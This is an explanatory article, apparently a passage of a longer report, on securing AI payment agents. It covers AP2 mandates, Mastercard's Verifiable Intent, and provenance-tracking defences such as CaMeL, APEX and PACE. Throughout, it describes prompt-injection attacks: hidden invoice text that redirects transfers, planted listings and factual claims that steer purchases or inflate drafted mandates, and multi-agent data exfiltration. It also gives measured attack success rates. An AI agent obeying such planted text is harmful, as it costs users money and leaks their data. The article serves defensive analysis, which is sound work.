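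When Ana is absent, each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so the agent cannot later pair it with a looser mandate she signed for something else. Her open payment mandate can contain a hash of her open checkout mandate, so the money she authorised for shoes can be spent only on purchases under that checkout mandate.

AP2 started with card purchases and has bank transfers on its roadmap, so it would not yet cover Ana's two €480 payments. A similar system for transfers would probably stop the unrequested payment, because a stranger's payment reference cannot create a mandate from Ana. To make that payment, the assistant would need her approval on the trusted surface or an open mandate that happened to cover the attacker's account.

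It could help with the redirected payment too. If the plumber signed his invoices, hidden text in a PDF could not change the account number without breaking the signature. The attacker would have to enrol as a merchant and sign a €480 invoice of his own. But Ana has never paid this plumber, so her bank would still need a way to tell which signing key is his.

### The most a shoe mandate can lose

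Suppose Ana wants to give a pair of running shoes as a monthly prize at her running club. She signs open mandates that let her agent spend up to €120 per purchase at three named shops, once a month, at most 12 times, with a total budget of €300. One of the shops carries a listing with planted text that leads her agent to the worst shoes the mandates permit.

Every check passes, because the shop is on her list and the price is under €120. The limits do cap what she can lose:

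maximum loss = the smaller of (total budget, limit per purchase × number of purchases)
= the smaller of (€300, €120 × 12)
= €300.

The agent would take at least three months to spend the €300 budget. Two purchases at €120 leave €60, so the payment company would have to reject a third at that price. If every permitted pair cost €120, Ana could lose at most €240, compared with €1,440 over the year without the budget.

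These figures assume that the shoes are worthless to her. If the agent pays €110 for a pair she values at €70, she loses €40, though she may be able to return them. The mandate limits her spending but doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well.

The cap also depends on someone keeping a running total, and the version 0.2 documentation does not settle who. If Ana's mandate allowed two cards from different providers and neither could see the other's total, the agent might spend €300 on each. An agent could also sign several closed mandates at once, before anyone had counted the first. The designers require the ordinary code around the model to prevent this, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

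The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit per purchase as a whole number of cents, then gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. Its budget example, 1000.00, seems to be in dollars. A payment company that misread Ana's limit of 12,000 cents (€120) as €12,000 would effectively have removed the limit.

The shoes are hard to specify. AP2's standard limit on goods is a list of product identifiers, so somebody has to find the acceptable pairs before Ana signs. The standard limit cannot express "any running shoes", though developers can define new kinds of limit. If the agent leaves the list out, the mandates permit anything the three shops sell for up to €120. A planted instruction could then make the agent buy a gift card, which a thief could spend if the agent also passed on the code.

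### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026 Mastercard published a related format, co-developed with Google, and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance as well. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate consent, while Mastercard's format standardises how they prove it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), still a draft at version 0.1, builds the proof from up to three layers of signatures.

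| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The customer's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| 2, immediate mode | The customer's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | The customer's device | The customer's limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
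| 3, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final basket, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer certifies the key that signs the next. A card network that trusts the credential provider can therefore confirm that the customer's device signed the limits, and then that the agent named in those limits signed the purchase. In immediate mode, the customer approves the exact purchase, such as three tennis balls for $5.99, and the agent only forwards it. In autonomous mode, the customer sets limits, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from one shop, and the agent chooses the items.

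Limits in this format last at most 30 days, so Ana would have to sign about a dozen times to cover a year of shoe purchases. Signing that often is a nuisance, but text that steered her agent could affect only a purchase or two before she looked at the limits again. AP2's designers recommend but do not require the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task.

Mastercard describes the result as evidence that the agent acted within the scope the customer delegated, which is a narrower claim than the format's name suggests. Software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. If Ana's limits describe blue trail shoes in size 39 and the agent buys red road shoes in size 44 from an approved shop, the purchase could pass an automatic check unless the limits also list the exact product.

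Pico (2026) argues in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* that the specification also leaves open whether an agent deserves trust. Pico writes for a company that has a product for this gap, but the point follows from the design, because an agent that has just read a malicious listing still signs with the same key.

### The agent drafts what the customer signs

Under AP2, the shopping agent writes the mandate and the customer approves it. Suppose Ana tells her agent to find running shoes for about €120 at three shops she knows. The agent checks prices online before it drafts the mandate, and it reads a page where an attacker has written that decent shoes now start at €180 and that a fourth shop is the safest place to buy them. The agent then drafts a mandate that allows spending up to €180 at any of the four shops.

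If Ana approves the draft mandate, every later check will enforce the attacker's limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, requires the companies in a purchase to enforce the signed limits but does not assume that those limits reflect what the customer wanted. Approving the draft is also riskier than approving one bad basket, because one careless fingerprint approval could cover a year of purchases.

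The trusted surface is the only check on the draft before Ana signs it. AP2 does not allow a language model to fill this role, so planted text cannot make the screen display anything other than the draft. When the customer will be absent, AP2 also requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants. A manipulated agent could give a reassuring account, so Ana should rely on the screen instead. But customers often approve such screens without much thought, and a list of shops and limits takes longer to check than one price.

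The screen must also show exactly what the customer is signing. In one of AP2's sample requests, the agent sends the customer's digital wallet two separate blocks of data. One contains the text for the approval screen, in this case a $150 rabbit, and the other contains the mandates to sign. A hurried developer might build a wallet that displays the first block without comparing it with the second. That wallet could show the customer the rabbit and obtain a signature for something else. AP2 requires a trusted surface to display the mandate's own contents, so a wallet that followed this rule would avoid the problem.

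It would be safer for Ana to enter the price, the shops and the budget on the trusted surface herself. The agent could still search for acceptable shoes, but strangers' text could no longer raise her spending limit or add a shop. She would have to do a little more work once, which seems reasonable for limits that will govern up to 12 purchases.

### When the provider's key signs

AP2 offers two ways to create a mandate. In one, the *user credential* model, a bank or another issuer gives the customer a digital credential in advance, and the trusted surface uses it to sign for her. A merchant or payment company that trusts the issuer can then accept her mandates for many different agents.

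In the *trusted agent provider* model, the company behind the agent shows the customer the mandate in its app, gets their approval and signs the mandate with its own key. This model is easier to launch because customers don't need a credential beforehand. But the signature proves only that the company signed, so anyone relying on the mandate has to trust the company that Ana saw and approved it.

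That is a problem in a dispute, because the company may be the party Ana blames. If a bug in its app created mandates without waiting for her fingerprint, the merchant would still see a valid signature. A thief who stole one provider key could also create mandates for every customer of that company. The designers require providers to keep the key away from the agent and to allow its use only through the trusted surface, but a merchant cannot confirm from a mandate that the provider did either.

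Verifiable Intent avoids part of this problem because the customer's own device signs the second layer. The signature is better evidence of Ana's involvement, since a company would need her device's key to fake it. It still depends on the app having shown her the right details when it asked her to sign.

The user credential model also requires trust in the issuer, which vouches that the trusted surface asks for consent before it signs. But if the issuer is Ana's bank and an unrelated company runs the agent, the agent's company cannot approve a purchase on its own. Payment companies could reasonably accept a provider's signature for small purchases and ask for a customer credential for large ones.

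### Tests of AP2 shopping agents

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether planted text could influence an AP2 agent before anyone signed a mandate. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. When a product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all 10 trials. Without the instruction, it ranked no irrelevant product first in 10 trials.

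In six of the 10 attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. The other four are weaker evidence because the planted product partly fitted the request.

Ten trials of one shopping task are enough to show that the attack can work, but not how often it would. If the true success rate were 75%, ten successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model, and an earlier version of AP2 with a different set of mandates. It measured rankings, not completed purchases. The customer still had to approve the basket and could have noticed the wrong brand.

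Debi and colleagues also tried to get the agent to reveal another customer's payment data, this time with malicious instructions from the person using the agent. The attack exposed data in 2 of 10 trials, and in 3 more the agent made a partial attempt to fetch it.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, from September 2026, answers several of these doubts with a larger set of tests on newer models. In its main tests, on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the researchers tried three attacks through a merchant's text:

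| What the merchant's text achieved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent fetched another customer's payment details | 90% |
| The agent assembled a validly signed basket that differed from what it had shown the user | 56% |
| The agent chose a more expensive product because of one factual claim | 73.3% |

The factual claim is the hardest attack to defend against because it contains no command that a model could be trained to ignore. The claim may be only that the cheaper shoe is out of stock or is an older version of the more expensive one, and a good shopper *should* consider such facts when they are true. This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies, so better models could help a great deal.

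The researchers also built a defence that checks the basket against the listing and stops the agent from naming another customer's account. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. These checks don't catch the factual claim, because the agent really does buy a product from the list at the listed price. The defence can only ask the customer to confirm spending that she has not authorised. If Ana had authorised €120, it would presumably not ask her to confirm a switch from €80 shoes to €115 shoes.

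### The designers' reply

AP2's security guidance assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If planted text leads an agent to a bad product, AP2 relies on the customer's limits to keep the damage "strictly bounded".

This is a sensible way to design a payment system around a model that nobody can fully trust. Ana can decide beforehand whether she is willing to risk €300, and an attacker cannot raise that figure with a cleverer instruction, provided the payment companies correctly total what has been spent. A filter that stops 99% of attacks does not limit how much she could lose to the rest.

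But a mandate restricts a purchase only if it contains limits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* reports that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the customer present creates mandates with no limits field, and that the accompanying software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. That is defensible when the customer approves the final basket, but the customer's inspection is then the only safeguard against a bad choice. The sample agent for purchases with the customer absent does set a price range and a list of payees.

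A mandate also cannot stop the agent from looking up somebody else's payment methods instead of the customer's, because the lookup happens before there is a basket to sign. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one set-up. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system. They conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the customer's intent when an attacker has manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

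Elsewhere, AP2's documentation goes further and describes user-signed mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", offering them as the answer to agents that make incorrect purchases. A closed mandate that Ana signed herself comes fairly close to such proof, provided she read it. An open mandate proves that she accepted certain limits, but she could still regret many purchases within them.

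### Mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute

After a purchase, the merchant returns a signed checkout receipt and the payment processor returns a signed payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of its corresponding closed mandate. An investigator can recompute the hashes, recheck the signatures and limits, and confirm that the mandates and receipts belong to the same purchase.

This evidence would settle some disputes quickly. If Ana's agent pays €180 when her signed mandate sets a €120 limit, the mandate shows that the payment company should have rejected the purchase. If a shop sends a different pair from the one in the basket it signed, the basket shows the shop's mistake. Merchants benefit too, because a customer who later regrets a purchase will find it hard to deny having approved the basket.

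In the steered purchase, however, Ana's limits, the agent's signature and the shop's receipt would all be in order whether or not planted text had influenced the choice of shoes. Like a valid session, they would not help an investigator determine whether it had. The investigator would need the product listing as the agent read it, which AP2's mandates do not record. The mandates could even hurt Ana, because they give the merchant proof that she signed permission for the agent to buy shoes at that shop for that price. Without them, the merchant might struggle to show that she had authorised the agent to shop at all. It would therefore be sensible for her to keep the agent's log alongside her mandates.

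Gathering the evidence may also be difficult. The card company normally has the payment mandate, while the agent and the merchant hold the checkout mandate. AP2 suggests that the card company could request the checkout mandate automatically, using the hash that both mandates share, but leaves the details for later. It also leaves open how long anyone must keep these records. According to PYMNTS, merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo has released a draft of its framework for agent payments and asked for feedback.

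Under EU law, an open mandate might count as consent to a series of payments, including one for shoes Ana dislikes. But signing it might not satisfy the EU rules on strong authentication, because dynamic linking requires a specific amount and payee, and her mandate gives only a maximum and three possible shops. Mastercard explicitly makes no claim that Verifiable Intent complies with those rules, and it leaves dispute resolution out of the specification.

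### Adoption by late 2026

Most of the large companies involved seem to agree that agent payments need a shared standard. The FIDO Alliance is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as the starting point for its work on agent purchases, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. A second FIDO group, on how people delegate actions to agents, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Payment companies including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay endorsed Verifiable Intent at its launch. Fourez (2026) promised in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* to build it into Mastercard's Agent Pay within months.

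Actual use of AP2 is harder to find. For a study published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment existed when they did the work. Google's sample agents use simulated payment companies. In its documentation, Google expects AP2 to become critical "in the near future", when customers delegate whole purchases. Its existing feature for automatic purchases simply buys from the store's website.

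Customers are already shopping through AI agents, before the standards are ready. According to Meta figures cited in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026), the company's Muse agent reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Shopping was its most common use, with purchases averaging over $200. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled answer to who is behind an agent's transaction or how anyone could confirm it.

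There is also more than one protocol. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make theirs work together. Until they do, Ana's agent will encounter shops that cannot read her mandate. AP2 has an error message for this case, and its designers suggest falling back to a purchase without the agent. But if the agent also holds her ordinary card number, planted text could send the agent to such a shop's normal checkout, where nobody would check her €120 limit. Her limits are much safer if the agent can only use a payment credential that requires a mandate.

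## Tracing payee and amount back to the customer

A mandate can stop Ana's agent from overspending, but it does not record where the agent found the details of a payment, such as the account number for a bank transfer. The agent's software could keep this record, which security researchers call *provenance*, by labeling each value it handles with its source, such as "typed by the customer" or "read from a PDF". Before a payment goes out, ordinary code would check the labels and refuse any order whose payee or amount came from an untrusted source.

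### A rule for transfers

Under the bank transfer rule in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the assistant may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source, or if the software cannot establish in advance that its source is trustworthy.

Labels have to survive calculations too, so a new value is only as trustworthy as the least trusted value that went into it:

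trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …).

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to pay an invoice minus the €50 deposit she has already paid. The €50 comes from her, but the total comes from the PDF, so the difference is tainted.

Language models make labels hard to maintain. If one model reads Ana's request together with a PDF, the software cannot tell which of the two led the model to write a particular account number. A cautious system would have to treat everything the model wrote afterwards as tainted, so it could not make any payments.

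### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, gets around this by using two models. One plans and never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text and has no tools. The software developer Simon Willison had proposed this split in 2023, and CaMeL added the labels. If Ana asked such a system to pay her plumber's invoice, it would work like this:

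1. The planning model reads Ana's request and writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and create a transfer with them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the PDF and labels the text as coming from outside.
3. The reading model receives that text and returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter stores both with the PDF's label.
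4. Before the transfer, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of code that look at the labels and allow or refuse the call.

Planted text can change the values that the reading model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program.

This is enough to stop Ana's unrequested payment. The planning model turns "summarise my spending" into a program that fetches the month's transactions and has the reading model summarise them. The program contains no transfer for the instruction in the one-cent payment reference to redirect. That instruction could still distort the summary, for example by adding a phishing message like the one in bunq's app.

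Many attacks fail at this point, before any label matters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that in *AgentDojo*'s simulated bank, 97 of the 144 combinations of customer task and attack need a tool call or a file that the customer's task would never involve. One example is an attempt to steal money when the customer has asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the customer's task could involve the tool calls and files the attack needs, so stopping the attack depends on the labels.

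CaMeL's original results are now mainly of historical interest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much model text, which makes each task more expensive.

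### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter that looks for injected instructions is easier to add to an existing assistant than tracing is. But like marking outside text or training the model to ignore commands in it, a filter depends on a model handling the text correctly, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences of these kinds, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, as Narisetty and colleagues recount, and human testers reached 100%. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write attacks and tested it on eight defences. None both resisted the attacks and stayed useful for ordinary tasks.

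A defence that works well on one benchmark can also work poorly on another. *APEX* (2026) compares a new defence with older ones, including spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model. On AgentDojo, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 0.2%. On another benchmark, where the attacker also controls some of the tools, it cut the rate only from 59.8% to 51.1%.

Rewording does not change where an account number came from, so a check on labels or fixed rules should hold up better. The evidence for this is limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, and found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one small model and one handwritten attack template. In *APEX*'s tests with attacker-controlled tools, however, adaptive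 attacks raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.8% to 26.3%.

### The cost in completed tasks

Two systems from October 2026 block most attacks while sacrificing far fewer tasks than CaMeL does. *APEX* turns the customer's request into a contract before the agent reads any outside text. The contract lists the actions the customer has authorised and where each value in them may come from. For example, it could let the agent take Ana's new rent from her landlord's letter but require the account number to come from her existing standing order. APEX also plants random markers in outside text. If a marker appears in a payment, the software refuses the order because the agent has used text it was not allowed to use.

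*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each tool call just before it runs. The software derives a permission from the customer's request, with limits such as purpose, budget and expiry, and compares the call's effects with that permission.

| AgentDojo test | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, new system | Attacks that beat the new system |
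|---|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7% | 76.3% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% | 5.1% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% | 8.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% | 0% |

The new systems reduce task completion by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, and CaMeL reduces it by 12 to 27. Results are comparable only within a row, because the two DeepSeek rows use the same model but differ by 13 points without any defence, and the attack rates for PACE are for whichever type of attack worked best.

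CaMeL does especially badly when the agent has to work out what to do as it goes. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed 0% to 3.75% of them, while PACE completed 61% to 74%. CaMeL probably scores so low because its planning model has to write its program before the agent reads the outside text.

Li and colleagues proved PACE's strongest guarantees for a strict version but tested a looser one, which can let a blocked call through if the customer's request covers its effects. The strict version would presumably complete fewer tasks.

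### An honest invoice has the same labels

Averages over AgentDojo don't show the problem with Ana's invoice. Because the account number and the amount both come from the PDF, the strict rule blocks the payment and saves her €480. But it would also block payment of the plumber's genuine invoice, because the values in that invoice have the same labels.

Banking has many tasks like this. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks without attacks, CaMeL and their extension of it each refused six. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies on, and 67% to 71% with them off. A customer whose assistant refused so many ordinary requests would soon look for one without the policies.

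Garby and colleagues built an agent that can make exceptions by letting its planning model *endorse* a value, which means declaring in the program that a later step can treat the value as trusted. The model does this before the agent reads anything from outside, so planted text cannot trigger the exception. A customer's instruction to "pay this invoice" would be a good reason to endorse the account number on the invoice. With endorsement, the agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

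That result is less reassuring for Ana than it sounds. Both successful attacks came from one combination of task and attack, in which the customer tells the agent to pay what a file says and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The researchers ran that combination three times on each of three models, and GPT-5.2 paid the attacker twice. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case in 2025 and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to stop.

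The labels were correct. The account number came from the file, and the customer had asked the agent to make the payment specified in the file, so better labelling would not have helped. Stopping this attack without also blocking legitimate invoices requires evidence about the account number from a source other than the invoice.

### What could vouch for the account number

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such evidence. Its system, PACT, sets a separate requirement for each field of a tool call. For example, a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. When a value fails its requirement, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that allows it for that field only. The bank could accept the plumber's account number as a payee without letting the same PDF supply, say, a new password.

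The simplest evidence that a payee traces back to the customer is an earlier payment to that payee. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a rule that the recipient must be someone the user named or who appears in the account's transaction history. In its example, a fake bill tells the agent to send money to an unfamiliar account. The agent tries to obey, and the rule blocks the call without anyone judging the bill's wording. *aiAuthZ* (2026) enforces a list of known payees from outside the agent's machine. It blocked seven calls that attackers had prompted in AgentDojo's bank, including payments and password changes.

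A real bank using the NOMOS rule should word it to count only accounts the customer has chosen to pay. Ana's attacker is already in her transaction history because he sent her one cent. If the rule counted incoming transfers, anyone could get onto her list by sending her a cent.

Checking for a saved payee doesn't help when Ana pays a plumber she has just hired. *Environment Steering* (2026) has a looser rule for bills, which requires the recipient's account to appear in a bill the agent fetched. This would stop the assistant from taking the number from another page, but the attacker's number would pass because it is in Ana's PDF, in white text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives an example of its check approving a payment whose account and amount both come from a file, because the file contains plain billing details and no commands to the AI. An attacker could try to pass this check by wording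 the hidden line as another billing detail.

A payee-name check counts as independent evidence only if the name comes from Ana, since an attacker can put a matching name and account number in the PDF. If Ana says "pay Marek Novak's invoice", the bank can send that name with the account number from the PDF, and the attacker's account will normally fail the check. If she says only "pay the plumber", the bank has no name to send, though it could look one up in contacts that she saved herself.

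A signed electronic invoice would settle more cases, provided the bank can tell which signing key belongs to the plumber. Keeping payment details apart from free text in the invoice would also help. In a test in *GreyZone* (2026), a banking assistant handles an invoice with a registered vendor and a separate note meant to redirect the payment to someone called Alice. Ordinary code could take the payee from the vendor field and ignore the note, which it cannot do with a PDF.

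| Rule for the account number | Genuine invoice from a new plumber | Ana's doctored invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana must type it herself | Refused until she does | Refused until she types the visible number |
| She must have paid it before | Refused | Refused |
| It must appear in the invoice | Paid | Attacker paid |
| The payee's bank must match it to a name Ana gave | Paid if the account is in that name | Refused, unless the attacker's account has the same name |
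| The plumber must have signed the invoice | Paid if he signs and the bank knows his key | Refused |

The amount is less worrying once something confirms that the account is the plumber's. If planted text changed €480 to €840, the money would still go to the real plumber, who could return it, and the attacker would gain nothing. Ana could also state the amount in her request, which would label it as coming from her.

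### When a label is wrong

All of this assumes the labels are accurate. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, including text copied from elsewhere. Suppose Ana copies all the text from the doctored PDF and pastes it into the chat. The pasted text includes the white text, so the software labels the attacker's account number as her own words.

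Software can also make mistakes when tracing a value to its source. PACT's automatic labelling identified the right source 77% of the time on 20 real tools, although Fan and colleagues designed it to treat a value as untrusted when its source was uncertain. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter lost the label marking a value as untrusted when a program inserted that value into longer text, and then treated the resulting text as trusted.

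A label can also disappear when one assistant passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Planted text in the database passed harmlessly through two of the agents. The coordinating agent then put the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications, whose planning model treated the message as instructions from its user. The notification agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

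The same thing could happen at Ana's bank if an outside assistant read her invoice and asked the bank's assistant to pay the number in it. The bank's assistant would treat the request as coming from its user and label the number as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this with a protocol that sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and attaches the labels to the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new protocol, though fewer tasks were completed with it.

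### What a bank could verify

A bank that runs its own assistant can check the labels itself, just before its payment system accepts an order. If the customer uses an outside assistant, the labels stay in the provider's software and the bank receives only the payee and the amount.

The provider could send a signed statement with each order of where the payment details came from, for example that the customer stated the amount and the account number came from a PDF. The bank could then ask for further evidence about the account number. But the bank would have to trust the provider, as it would with a mandate signed by the provider, and a provider that expected to bear the loss would have a reason to claim that the customer had supplied the number. Such statements would be most useful under a contract that made the provider pay for false ones.

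PACE would let the bank check more, because it produces certificates that a separate program can verify from the record of the agent's actions, without running the agent again. The bank could confirm that the check followed the rules and that the certificate covers the order it received. It would still depend on the provider for the record, and Dai and colleagues' tests of coding agents showed that software can falsify its own record as it runs. The bank would also receive more of Ana's private data than it needs to make a payment.

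*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that no common standard has emerged for sending this kind of evidence with agent payments. It sketches an "evidence envelope" that would tie a payment to its mandate, budget, counterparty and receipts. The envelope would identify the party being paid but not record where the agent found the account number, so a bank could receive a complete envelope for Ana's redirected payment.

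*Provable Authority* (2026) comes closer, with a scheme for companies whose agents pay invoices. The agent creates a proof for each payment, and the software checks it against the agent's limits before submitting the order. A routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor goes through automatically. A payment above the agent's limit needs evidence that verifies the payee and the destination account, as well as a manager's approval of that exact transaction. This suits a company with regular suppliers and staff who approve payments, but Ana has neither and is paying a new plumber.

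Ana's bank could check the payee without any statement from the provider. It already knows which accounts she has paid. For a new payee, it could have her enter the plumber's name in its own app and check that name against the account in the order. An attacker would then need an account in the plumber's name, even if the provider's labels were wrong or missing.
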